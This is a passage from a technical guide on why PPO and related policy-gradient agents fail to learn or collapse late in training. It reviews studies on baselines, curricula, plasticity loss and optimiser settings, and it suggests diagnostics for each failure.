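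This is a worst case, and the theorem applies only to tasks with an enormous number of states, proportional to (1 − γ)⁻⁶. At γ = 0.97, that is about 1.4 billion times an unspecified constant. But the gradients are exact and the agent starts equally often in every state, which rules out two common explanations for slow learning.

The result covers only the plain policy gradient. The natural policy gradient divides each sampled action's update by its probability, which cancels the factor that makes learning slow. With exact gradients, its learning time grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ). Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of TRPO and PPO, which are based on it. But PPO's clipped steps only resemble natural-gradient steps, and dividing by a small probability causes problems when the agent has to learn from samples.

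### Committing too early

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this problem with two actions that earn 1 and 0. They used the sampled natural gradient with a fixed baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline makes the rewards 2 and 1. Both are positive, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely. An agent that happens to try the worse action several times may never try the other again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that ended up with the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

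Baselines affect learning in ways that noise reduction, the usual explanation for them, cannot fully account for. For any policy, one baseline gives the lowest variance, and moving it up or down by the same amount raises the variance equally. Chung and colleagues moved it by 0.5 in each direction on a task with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some of 15 runs settled on the second-best action with the lower baseline, while every run found the best action with the higher one.

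They also proved that the lowest-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action on this task, while a higher-variance baseline between the two best rewards always leads to the right one. V(s), the baseline that a critic estimates, worked in all 15 runs. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that using V(s) makes the sampled natural gradient converge to the best policy, because the updates become less aggressive.

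The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal in the farthest room. Lowering the baseline by 1 made the policy settle so early that it reached no goal within the time limit. The program computed all action values exactly, so critic errors could not be the cause.

In PPO and A2C, a critic that underestimates returns has the same effect as a low baseline. Underestimation is likely early in training if all rewards are positive and the critic's predictions start near zero. Common PPO code removes most of the resulting shift in the advantages by subtracting their average in each minibatch, but A2C code often omits this step. However, the proofs concern the natural gradient. For the plain gradient on the two-action task, Chung and colleagues proved eventual convergence, but in their experiments the policy could still remain stuck near the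 wrong action.

An entropy bonus keeps probabilities away from zero. With a bonus of weight τ, Mei and colleagues proved that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, but the policy converges to one that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the action's reward, instead of to the best policy. For the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, that policy picks the best action 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.01. The smaller bonus gives a better final policy but a weaker guarantee, because the number of updates that the proof requires before the best action is the most likely one grows with e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and over 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

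The bonus also spreads the policy over all actions, without favouring those the agent knows little about. It can help the agent retry a single neglected action but is unlikely to produce a particular sequence of 30 actions.

### Sudden drops in return near a good policy

An agent that receives plenty of reward can lose most of it after a small change in its weights. Suppose a simulated walker earns 4 points per step for 1,000 steps. If a small update makes it fall at step 200 and the episode ends there, the return drops from 4,000 to 800. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) examines such effects by varying a single weight of a trained humanoid policy. According to the paper, ending episodes after a fall adds discontinuities to the return, although this rule has worked well for methods like PPO.

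Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured how much the return depends on the next minibatch. They trained PPO on four Brax tasks for 60 million steps, with ten seeds each. Starting from the same policy each time, they made many separate updates, each with a different minibatch, and recorded the return after each one. The table shows the standard deviation of these returns, for PPO and for two attempts to reduce it:

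| Task | PPO | PPO that rejects risky updates | PPO with a penalty on extreme returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 196 |

On Walker2d, two policies that differ only in their last minibatch could easily have returns 800 points apart. The standard deviations do not show whether a few updates caused a collapse or most updates changed the return moderately. They are also measured in each task's own points, so the rows are not directly comparable.

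The method in the middle column, from earlier work by Rahn and colleagues, tries out possible updates and rejects those that too often lead to very low returns. This takes a lot of extra simulation. Jabs and colleagues instead gave PPO a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and lowered the advantage in states where extreme returns were likely. This cut the spread on Walker2d by 75% at a similar average return, but increased the spread on HalfCheetah. Without the lowered advantage, the new critic increased the spread on Walker2d to a standard deviation of 1,246.

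Other studies found that returns vary much more smoothly around trained policies. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted returns around PPO and SAC policies trained on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid. The peaks looked almost round and far smoother than those from optimising a fixed sequence of joint forces. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) made similar plots for PPO by changing the policy weights in random directions and averaging ten episodes at each point. A different way of controlling the joints enlarged the high-return area only slightly.

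These results may be compatible. A network has thousands of weights, so a plot along two random directions can easily miss a steep drop in the direction of an actual update. Averaging over episodes also hides occasional falls.

Randomness in the policy smooths the landscape too. Suppose an action of up to 1.0 earns 1,000 points and anything higher earns nothing. If an update moves the mean of a Gaussian policy from 0.9 to 1.1, the expected reward changes as follows:

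| Standard deviation of the policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 579 | 421 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0 |

The narrow policy scores higher before the update but loses everything afterwards. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports that more random policies smooth the objective landscape in complex environments. It also reports that optimisation was difficult in a small grid world even with exact gradients, so the shape of the objective can hinder optimisation even without sampling noise.

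To check for sudden drops in return, one can load a saved policy with its optimiser state, make 20 separate updates from it, each on a different batch, and evaluate each result over many episodes. Evaluating the unchanged policy 20 times shows how much of the spread comes from chance differences between episodes. If the low returns disappear when the learning rate is ten times smaller, the updates were too large for this part of the landscape. If they remain, keeping the policy more random may help.

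### One level or many

PPO may learn a hard level only after training on random ones, as it did on the Kinetix level Car-Ramp. A single hard level may give no reward for partial skills, which PPO can learn separately on a varied set of levels.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) provide the broadest evidence on how the number of levels affects training. They trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each of the 16 Procgen games, with 200 million steps per run and four seeds per set. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels raised the score on the training levels themselves. This is surprising because the agent gets less practice on each level, an average of 20,000 steps with 10,000 levels but only 2,000 with 100,000. In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the data set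 grows.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Procgen levels vary widely in difficulty, so an agent can learn a skill on an easy level and use it on a harder one. This is their interpretation of the curves. The smallest set had 100 levels, so the experiment does not show what happens on a single level.

*Enhanced POET* (2020) tested PPO directly on hard obstacle courses. The courses came from POET, a program that invents them for a two-legged walker and trains an agent for each. POET makes small changes to existing courses, keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tests whether an agent from one course does better on another than that course's own agent. Wang, Lehman and colleagues took 15 courses that POET had solved, one each from the early, middle and late stages of each of five runs, and trained PPO from scratch on each course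 with five seeds, using as much simulated experience as POET had needed to reach it.

PPO solved early courses but none of the late ones. A handmade curriculum then started PPO on flat ground and raised the obstacles to their full height in steps of 2%. PPO still did significantly worse than POET on the late courses, so raising the difficulty gradually was not enough. The researchers credit POET's success to agents that moved between courses, since a way of walking learned on one course can be what another requires.

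The comparison favours POET because it includes only courses that POET had solved. POET also trains its agents with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, so the results do not show that PPO would have succeeded inside POET. But evolution strategies also failed on the late courses when trained on them directly, which suggests that training on other courses first mattered more than the choice of algorithm. PPO may also have been held back by taking only 16 gradient steps on each batch of 65,536 transitions, since too few steps per batch can prevent learning on their own.

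These courses reward all forward movement, so a lack of reward cannot explain the failures. However, an agent loses 100 points when it falls, so it may score higher by stopping in front of an obstacle than by trying clumsily to cross it.

The same trap appears in *Meta Arcade* (Staley, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2021), a set of 24 simple games. In some of them, crossing the screen earns 100 points and hitting a hazard loses 100. An agent that gets across in 30% of its attempts and hits a hazard in the rest averages −40, while one that never moves scores 0. Staying still therefore scores higher until the agent gets across in at least half of its attempts.

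PPO learned 18 of the games within ten million frames. On the other six, its scores mostly ended near −100 or 0, meaning that it lost or avoided playing. Staley and colleagues designed curricula for five of these six, keeping training at ten million frames. In one game, the obstacles were at first small, slow or absent. The range of difficulty widened over the first four million frames, the easy versions disappeared over the next four million, and the agent played only the original game for the last two million. With curricula, PPO reached high scores on all five games. Each result comes from a single run, so the failure rate is unknown, but five changes from failure to success are unlikely to be luck alone.

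### When more levels do not help

A single level is often the easier task, because the agent can memorise it. In the Procgen experiments, agents trained on small sets of levels scored much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where the agent moved to the next level after a success and returned to the first after a failure. In most games the agent mastered the first several levels, but testing it on levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing general. Memorisation may be enough for someone who needs good performance on one fixed level.

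Even this agent rarely got past the 20th level. An agent that completes each level 90% of the time reaches the 21st in only 12% of its episodes, so it gets little practice there. Starting some episodes at later levels would remove this obstacle.

More varied levels are also harder for the network to learn. In the same study, a small network commonly used for Atari almost completely failed to train on the full range of Procgen levels. Adding levels to help an agent with one hard level can therefore cause a new failure if the network is too small.

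PPO's networks can also degrade under curricula that adapt to the agent, as they can on an unchanging task. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) reported this in Kinetix in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*. They mainly studied prioritised level replay, which replays levels where returns exceeded the critic's predictions. They compared small, medium and large settings, which allow increasingly complex levels, with five seeds and usually two billion steps per run.

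In the large setting, the weights grew the most, the features became less varied, and the critic got worse at ranking states by the return that followed. The curriculum also kept choosing levels that had high priority but from which the agent could learn little. The researchers measure how much the agent can learn from a level by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves it. This is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves, just as the gradient in the two-action example is zero when π is 0 or 1.

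The researchers then kept the same selection rule and tried two remedies. Weight clipping limits the size of each weight. Categorical value prediction makes the critic assign probabilities to ranges of return instead of predicting a single number. Together they raised success rates and returns in all three settings, though weight clipping alone did about as well in the large one. In longer runs on small levels, ordinary PPO's return fell between two and five billion steps, while the modified agent's kept rising.

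The remedies also helped when the agent trained on random levels without adaptive selection, so the curriculum was not the only problem. Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the degradation, since several symptoms changed together and they tested only PPO on Kinetix. An agent may fail under a curriculum because its network has stopped learning well, even if the levels are suitable.

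### Tests that separate the task from the learner

The easiest test is to count successes in the training data. If the same policy has run for 10,000 episodes without reaching the goal, its success rate is probably below 0.03%, and tuning the learning rate is unlikely to help. If successes occur but never become more frequent, the reward is reaching the agent, and the problem is more likely to be the code, the settings or the size of the updates.

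The next check is whether the reward favours the desired behaviour. A person or a handwritten program can demonstrate the task through the agent's training code, with the same observations, actions, time limit and reward scaling. If the demonstration scores lower than the trained agent, the agent has found a higher-scoring behaviour than the desired one, and the reward needs correcting.

The comparison should include the discounted return, because that is what the critic predicts. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 points after 500 steps, or stay where it is and collect 0.01 points per step:

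| | Undiscounted return | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 10 | 0.07 |
| Stay for 500 steps | 5 | 0.99 |

Staying is the better choice under the agent's training objective. Raising γ to 0.999 makes going to the goal better, with a discounted return of about 6.1, compared with 3.9 for staying.

If the demonstration scores higher by both measures, the agent has missed a better policy. The probability that the agent's policy gives to each demonstrated action can help explain why. A single step with a probability of 0.001 shows where the policy has committed too early. If every step has a probability of about 0.5, the obstacle is more likely the length of the sequence.

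**Easier start states.** If a demonstration is available, episodes can start near its end, and the starting point can move back towards the normal start as the agent succeeds. Srinivasan and colleagues did this on BabyAI with 1,000 demonstrations per level. In one version, they moved the start back a step whenever the success rate reached 90%. They counted a level as solved only when the agent succeeded from normal starts.

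| Level | Average length of a demonstration | Frames for plain PPO | Frames with easier starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 6 steps | 3.5 million | 4.2 million |
| PutNextLocal | 13 | 80 million | 58 million |
| UnlockPickup | 20 | not solved | 1.5 million |
| UnlockPickupDist | 27 | not solved | 37 million |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 35 | not solved | 2.6 million |
| Pickup | 54 | 76 million | not solved |

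The criterion was 99% success on the first five levels and 95% on Pickup, which has more rooms. On the three levels that plain PPO could not solve, only the start states were changed, not the algorithm. This is strong evidence that PPO had failed because it rarely or never reached the goal, not because it could not represent or learn the solution.

If the agent fails even when it starts two steps from the goal, exploration is not the main problem. The observation may lack something the agent needs, such as whether it is carrying a key, or the program may contain a bug. If the agent learns from starts near the goal but stops learning when the start is moved back to a certain point, the action required at that point is the one to examine.

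**Denser reward.** Where no demonstration exists, a temporary reward for progress can serve the same purpose. A careless bonus can change which policy is best, for example if an agent can collect it repeatedly by walking back and forth. To prevent this, choose a number Φ(s) that measures progress in each state and add

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the first and last terms. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, they add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. No behaviour can change that sum, so the best policy remains the same.

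If the agent learns with the bonus and still succeeds after the bonus is removed, the original reward was too rare. The bonus has to reward progress towards a solution. On Car-Ramp, the car must back away from its goal before it can jump, so a bonus for getting closer would discourage it from backing away. Φ could instead measure how far the car has got through a demonstrated run.

A negative result from either test is harder to interpret. On Pickup, plain PPO succeeded but training from easier starts failed, apparently because the demonstrations were so long that the agent spent most of its training on intermediate stages. A shorter version of the task, with the same observations and actions, is worth trying before concluding that the learner is at fault. If PPO solves that version from its normal start, the code and the network can at least handle this kind of problem.

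## Watching a long run for late collapse

An agent that has learned its task can lose the ability to do it if training continues. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on the four-legged walker Ant for 50 million steps in an environment that never changed. The average return over 30 runs rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Returns also fell substantially on Hopper and Walker in runs of up to 100 million steps. Experiments on these tasks usually stop at about three million steps, close to when the return on Ant peaked.

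Dohare and colleagues see two problems in this result. The agent forgot a good policy, and it lost plasticity, meaning that it could not relearn that policy, although the same network had learned it from its initial weights within three million steps.

### How a network loses a policy, and how to measure it

The last hidden layer of a policy network turns each state into a list of numbers, its features. The output layer computes the action probabilities from these features, so the agent can act differently in two states only if their features differ.

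Long training can make the features less distinct. As the weights grow, the inputs to the hidden units grow too, and a ReLU unit dies if its input becomes negative in every state. If many units die, or several start responding the same way, the network has fewer distinct features for separating states. An update for one state then changes the policy more in other states.

Feature rank is roughly the number of independent directions that the features use. To measure it, run the policy network on a batch of N states and put the features into a matrix with N rows and one column for each of the D units. The singular values of this matrix, q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ q_D, give the strength of the features along D perpendicular directions. Moalla and colleagues define the rank as the smallest k for which

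(q₁² + … + q_k²) / (q₁² + … + q_D²) > 0.99

Dohare and colleagues don't square the singular values, which can change the rank a lot. Suppose a layer of 64 units has singular values of 100, 10 and 5, and the other 61 are all 1. The rank is 2 with squaring and 63 without it. Moalla and colleagues compared five definitions and found that the ranks mostly rose and fell together, so the change in rank during a run is more informative than its value.

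A dead neuron gives nearly the same output in every state. Moalla and colleagues count a ReLU unit as dead if its output is zero throughout the batch, and a hyperbolic tangent unit as dead if the standard deviation of its output is below 0.001. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found growing numbers of inactive units, which it calls dormant neurons, in various algorithms and environments.

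A more direct test of plasticity measures how well the network can fit random targets:

1. Initialise a second network in the same way as the agent's. Let it act in the environment, and store the states it visits and its outputs. Moalla and colleagues stored 36,000 steps on Atari and 4,000 on MuJoCo.
2. At each checkpoint, copy the agent's network and train the copy to reproduce the stored outputs, always with the same learning rate and number of passes.
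3. Record the remaining error, which they call the capacity loss. If it rises from one checkpoint to the next, the network is losing plasticity.

The test trains only a copy, so it does not disturb the run. It takes more compute than the other two measurements, and Moalla and colleagues ran it 41 times in each training run.

### Collapse on Atari and MuJoCo

Moalla and colleagues used these measurements to study PPO with the usual networks and mostly standard settings. They varied the number of epochs and ran five seeds for each setting.

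| | Atari | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6 games | Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid |
| Length of a run | 100 million frames | 5 million steps |
| Epochs | 4, 6 or 8 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025, constant | 0.0003, constant |
| Activation function | ReLU | hyperbolic tangent or ReLU |
| Policy's feature rank declined | in 5 of 6 games | in 7 of 8 combinations of task and activation |
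| Return collapsed | in 3 of 6 games | in 3 of 4 tasks |

More epochs made the features degrade and the collapse happen sooner. But even with four epochs, the lowest setting, PPO collapsed on the Atari games Phoenix and Name This Game when trained for long enough. Moalla and colleagues also reproduced the collapse with CleanRL, so a bug in their own code is an unlikely explanation.

The inputs to the policy's last hidden layer grew in every game and task. The feature rank often fell later, and in some runs it collapsed with the return. The error on random targets increased for both the actor and the critic, and the actor's rose sharply around the collapse.

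In most environments, the critic deteriorated only after the return had fallen, so it was not the usual cause of the collapse. On Phoenix, its rank was still high when the policy collapsed. But on Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, the critic's rank collapsed first.

### Why the collapsed policy looks random

On Atari, the collapsed policies had high entropy. This is the opposite of the better-known failure in which a policy settles on one action and stops exploring. The output layer computes

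logits = W h + b

where h is the list of features, W the weights and b the biases. If every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, h is zero and the logits equal b in every state. The agent then picks its actions with the same, nearly even, probabilities whatever it observes. In CartPole, such a policy would push left half the time even when the pole was falling to the right.

This also explains why further training does not help. With h at zero, no gradient reaches W or the earlier layers. Training can still change b, but that only makes an action more or less likely in all states at once.

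If you looked only at average entropy, an agent with a collapsed policy would seem to be exploring well. But in a collapsed policy, each action's probability stops varying between states, so measuring that variation reveals the collapse. Moalla and colleagues found that with continuous actions, the variation could either drop or explode.

### How degraded features defeat clipping

Updates for other states can push a clipped ratio past its limit. Moalla and colleagues show how degraded features make this worse in an example with two states, x and y, and two actions. All hidden units but one are dead, so each state has a single feature, φ(x) or φ(y) = αφ(x). The logits are θ₁φ and θ₂φ, and the log-odds of the first action are

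log [ π(a₁|s) / π(a₂|s) ] = (θ₁ − θ₂) φ(s)

The log-odds in y are always α times those in x, so an update for x that raises the log-odds there by u changes those in y by αu, whether or not y's own samples are clipped.

In an example with α = 3 and a clipping range of ε = 0.1, the first action has a positive advantage in both states and starts with probability 0.5, so clipping should stop its probability at 0.55. State y reaches 0.55 first, when the probability in x is only 0.517. The samples from y then stop contributing gradient, but those from x keep raising the probability in both states until x also reaches 0.55. By then the probability in y is 0.646, a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.1.

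With α = −1, an update that raises the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 in state x lowers it to 0.45 in state y, although the action is good in both.

When a network has many varied features, the feature vectors of two states usually point in different directions, so an update for one state affects the other less. The example keeps the features fixed, so it explains why clipping fails after they degrade but not why they degrade.

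Measurements from real runs fit this account. Clipping should keep ratios from falling far below 1 − ε, but on Phoenix and other games, the ratios below that limit were much lower when the features were poor. Among runs with rich features, these ratios had no clear relationship to feature quality. On MuJoCo, ratios became so extreme before a collapse that they had to be capped at 10¹² to compute averages. After a collapse, the policy hardly changes, so the ratios return to the clipping interval and look healthy again.

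### Penalising changes in the features

Moalla and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty to PPO's loss:

c × (sum over states of ‖z_new(s) − z_old(s)‖²)

Here z is the vector of pre-activations in the last hidden layer, and z_old comes from the policy that collected the batch. The penalty acts on pre-activations because a dead ReLU unit would block any gradient from its output. The researchers did not tune c. They set it to 1 on Atari, which made the penalty about as large as PPO's own objective.

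On Phoenix and Name This Game, the penalty raised the feature rank, reduced the number of dead neurons and lowered the error on random targets. None of the 15 runs on either game collapsed. Of all the remedies tested, this one improved the features and the ratios most consistently. However, it compares the network only with the version that collected the current batch, so the features can still drift a little with every batch.

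Another experiment had the actor and critic share all layers except the last. On Phoenix and Name This Game, where rewards are frequent, this made poor final returns less common, although it lowered the highest feature ranks. On Gravitar, the feature rank and the return both collapsed completely. Sharing layers also hurt on Phoenix when 90% of the rewards were hidden at random and nothing else was changed. When rewards are rare, the critic's features deteriorate, and sharing layers causes that to harm the policy too.

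### Adam's two decay rates

Adam's running average of the gradient usually has a decay rate of 0.9. The average of squared gradients, whose square root is the divisor, has a rate of 0.999, so the divisor reacts much more slowly than the numerator. Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then jumps to a constant large value. Adam's steps, in multiples of the learning rate, are then:

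| Steps since the jump | Decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 | Both 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

When Adam's two decay rates are equal, a step cannot exceed the learning rate, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) describes earlier work in which Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed a modified Adam as a remedy for what they called policy collapse.

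In the later experiments by Dohare and colleagues, Adam's standard decay rates repeatedly caused very large weight changes, and setting both rates to 0.99 made these changes much smaller. On a version of Ant whose friction changed every two million steps, PPO performed much better with equal rates, but its return still declined. The results were similar with constant friction, and the weights kept growing with either choice of rates.

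Moalla and colleagues separately tested setting both of Adam's decay rates to 0.9 and resetting its averages after every rollout. Both changes improved the features on Atari and sometimes the return, but neither prevented collapse, and both did poorly on Gravitar. In *Self-Driving Car Racing*, a student project, Yuwono, Gan and Christopher (2024) tried equal rates after PPO became unstable at 600,000 steps on a racing game. The agent learned faster but also collapsed quickly. This comparison is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the larger studies' finding that equal decay rates do not reliably prevent collapse.

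### Keeping weights small and replacing idle units

L2 regularisation pulls every weight towards zero at each step. On Ant with constant friction, Dohare and colleagues found that a strong pull prevented the collapse but kept the agent stuck on a mediocre policy, while a weaker pull allowed large declines. On Walker, some decline remained even with L2.

Their own method, continual backpropagation, gradually replaces the units that the network uses least. It scores each hidden unit by a running average of

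|output of the unit| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

and reinitialises the units with the lowest scores. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the policy does not change at that moment. The unit is then safe from replacement for 10,000 updates. With 256 units per layer and a replacement rate of 0.0001, the method replaces at most one unit per layer in about 40 updates. Combined with weak L2, it prevented the decline on Ant, Hopper and Walker, and on Ant the return continued to improve throughout the 50 million steps. The results depended strongly on the replacement rate, so it may need tuning on a new task.

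ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, also recycles dormant neurons. Dohare and colleagues tried 15 settings of it on Ant in a preliminary comparison. The best setting beat standard PPO but did worse than L2, and its performance still declined.

### Remedies tested on changing tasks

Juliani and Ash compared a longer list of remedies, but mostly on tasks that changed. They trained PPO in ten rounds on small grid mazes and on CoinRun, a Procgen game. In one experiment, each round used 100 new levels from the same distribution. A network that kept its weights from the previous round did worse than one that started from random weights, even though the new levels were no harder.

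L2 regularisation, layer normalisation and two other methods that keep weights near their initial distribution worked well. One of the two penalises distance from the initial weights. The other, soft shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by 0.999999 after each gradient step and adds a tiny amount of fresh random initialisation. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 693,000 steps. Resetting the output layer did not solve the problem, nor did plasticity injection, which adds a new output layer beside the old one.

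These results may not carry over to a fixed task. Juliani and Ash found no collapse in longer runs without any change of levels. Their best evidence from a fixed environment comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent sees new rooms as it explores. Over 20 runs, PPO with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states scored higher when combined with either soft shrink and perturb or the penalty on distance from the initial weights.

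Layer normalisation is the better-supported choice here, because Juliani and Ash tested it in PPO. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased plasticity loss, but they tested a relative of batch normalisation on a stream of image-recognition tasks. Moalla and colleagues used networks without layer normalisation, so their collapse rates may not apply to networks with it.

Later studies mostly support limits on the weights:

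- *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO to keep a flying robot hovering. Dormant units accumulated during long training in wind, but L2 kept performance good both with and without wind.
- Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared several remedies on Kinetix under an adaptive curriculum and got the best results among methods that control the weights by clipping them.
- Mayor and colleagues found that running more parallel environments raised PPO's feature rank and reduced dormancy on four Atari games, without any change to the network.

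*Plasticine* (2025) is a software framework for comparing such remedies, first on ordinary Atari games and then on tasks that change more and more. Its Atari games let researchers check whether the remedies also work on fixed tasks.

### Do degraded features cause the collapse?

Bad performance could cause a low feature rank. An agent that fails early in every episode sees only a few kinds of state, so its features vary less even if the network is unharmed. Moalla and colleagues computed the rank on the states the current policy visited, which leaves this possibility open. The error on random targets does not have this problem, because that test uses the same data throughout.

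The feature penalty can prevent collapse, but it does not isolate the effect of the features. The action probabilities depend on the features, so limiting changes in the features also limits changes in the policy. The runs might have survived because each update was smaller. The experiment with hidden rewards is stronger evidence that damaged features can harm a policy, because the same change to the network helped when rewards were frequent and hurt when they were rare. The changes to Adam improved the features but did not reliably prevent collapse.

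Moalla and colleagues claim a causal link mainly around the time of the collapse, when poor features weaken clipping and large policy changes may damage the features further. They do not establish what starts the decline. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown and uses performance to measure plasticity indirectly. This is reasonable for comparing remedies, but it cannot show whether lost plasticity caused the poor performance.

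*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival explanation for robot tasks, based on the shrinking standard deviation σ of Gaussian policies. As σ shrinks, the gradient grows, and the paper proves that under some conditions the curvature of the objective also grows, at least as fast as 1/σ². Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. If the curvature is 1/σ², that limit is 0.02 at σ = 0.1 and 0.0002 at σ = 0.01.

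One experiment tested this on a fixed task in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. It used 30 seeds and reset σ to its initial value every 500 rounds. The gradient and curvature changed with σ about as the theory predicts. The resets also improved performance and made results more consistent between seeds.

In another experiment, on Ant with changing friction, standard PPO collapsed as σ shrank. When Grieco and colleagues made σ follow the same course as in runs with L2, PPO did about as well as with L2. They conclude that σ alone can fully explain the success of several plasticity remedies. Without random noise in the actions, the final policies from continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than those from L2, which reverses the ranking that Dohare and colleagues reported.

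A shrinking σ cannot explain late collapse on Atari, where actions are discrete and the policy has no σ. The collapsed Atari policies also became more random, whereas a shrinking σ makes a policy less random. Late collapse probably has at least two causes, and logging both σ and feature rank can help tell them apart.

All of these experiments used PPO, so they do not show how often A2C collapses. As Moalla and colleagues suggest, A2C may be less vulnerable to the effects of old data because it passes over each batch only once.

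### What to log

Most of these measurements are cheap enough to make about a thousand times per run, as Moalla and colleagues did.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Size of the inputs to the last hidden layer | growth that speeds up |
| Feature rank | a steady fall, or a single-digit value on Atari |
| Share of dead neurons | a steady rise |
| Variation of each action's probability between states | a fall towards zero while entropy rises |
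| Average of the ratios below 1 − ε | a sudden drop |
| σ of a Gaussian policy, and size of the gradient | σ shrinking while the gradient grows |
| Error on random targets, at each checkpoint | a rise well above the untrained network's error |

Growing inputs are the earliest sign, but they appeared in every task that Moalla and colleagues tested, including those where training never collapsed. They therefore justify watching the rank and the dead neurons more closely, but not stopping the run. Extreme ratios appear late, around the time of the collapse.

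The feature rank should be computed both on the current batch and on a fixed set of states saved while the agent was doing well. If the rank falls only on the current batch, the agent is probably seeing less varied states. If it also falls on the saved states, the network itself has changed.

### When to restore a checkpoint

A single minibatch can shift the return considerably, so a brief drop is not a collapse. If the return drops but the rank and the number of dead neurons are steady, it is worth evaluating the policy on more episodes and waiting a few more batches. If the return stays flat while these measurements look healthy, the updates may be too large. Continuing from a checkpoint with smaller updates can test this.

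If the return has stayed below half its peak and most units in the last layer are dead, waiting is unlikely to help. The studies above did not test restoring checkpoints, so the following advice is inferred from the mechanism. If, for example, the rank starts to fall at 45 million steps, the return peaks at 60 million and the collapse comes at 70 million, the checkpoint from 60 million may be the best one to keep as the finished agent, if new episodes confirm its score. For further training, a checkpoint from before 45 million should be safer, because the network was already deteriorating by 60 million.

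Continuing from the earlier checkpoint with the same settings may lead to the same collapse. It makes sense to restart from it twice, once unchanged as a control and once with fewer epochs, a feature penalty or L2 regularization. If a Gaussian policy's σ has become very small, resetting σ is another option. The original run still counts as a failure when measuring how reliably PPO trains, even if a restarted run succeeds.

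### How a falling learning rate hides the problem

Moalla and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, but many PPO programs lower it to zero over the run. This can prevent a collapse simply by ending learning before the damage is complete. Suppose, as a rough model, that damage builds up in proportion to the learning rate and that a run with a constant rate collapses after 60 million steps. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 100 million steps, the total damage equals that of 50 million steps at the full rate, so the run ends with a good policy. With 200 million steps planned, the rate falls more slowly and the agent collapses after about 74 million.

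Grieco and colleagues provide direct evidence that lowering the learning rate can prevent collapse without restoring the ability to learn. On Ant with changing friction, they lowered PPO's learning rate in proportion to σ². The return no longer collapsed, but it stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

Annealing is still useful for someone who needs one good agent by a planned date. Someone who wants to know whether the network could have continued learning can run the random-target test on the final network, using the learning rate from the start of training, and compare the error with an untrained network's. They can also continue training from a mid-run checkpoint at a constant learning rate, well past the planned end. If the return then collapses, the schedule was hiding the problem.

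## Deciding whether to change the algorithm

When PPO keeps failing, whether another algorithm will help depends on the cause. PPO makes several passes over each batch, so if that causes the failure, A2C may do better because it makes only one. If the problem is that policy-gradient methods discard their data after each update, the replacement has to store old experience. Some failures come from the neural networks and will probably recur with any algorithm that uses them.

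### Trying A2C first

A2C is easy to try because, as Huang and colleagues showed, PPO code runs A2C when given A2C's settings. They point out that earlier studies comparing PPO with A2C were therefore comparing two sets of PPO hyperparameters. If A2C works where PPO fails, restoring PPO's settings a few at a time should show which ones caused the failure.

A2C seldom outscores PPO. In the 2017 Atari results from Schulman and colleagues, PPO had the higher final score on 40 of the 49 games and A2C on 8, with a tie on Venture, even though A2C's settings had been tuned for this benchmark. A2C did clearly better on BeamRider (3,032 against 1,590) and RoadRunner (32,810 against 25,076), but with only three seeds per game, some of its eight wins may be luck.

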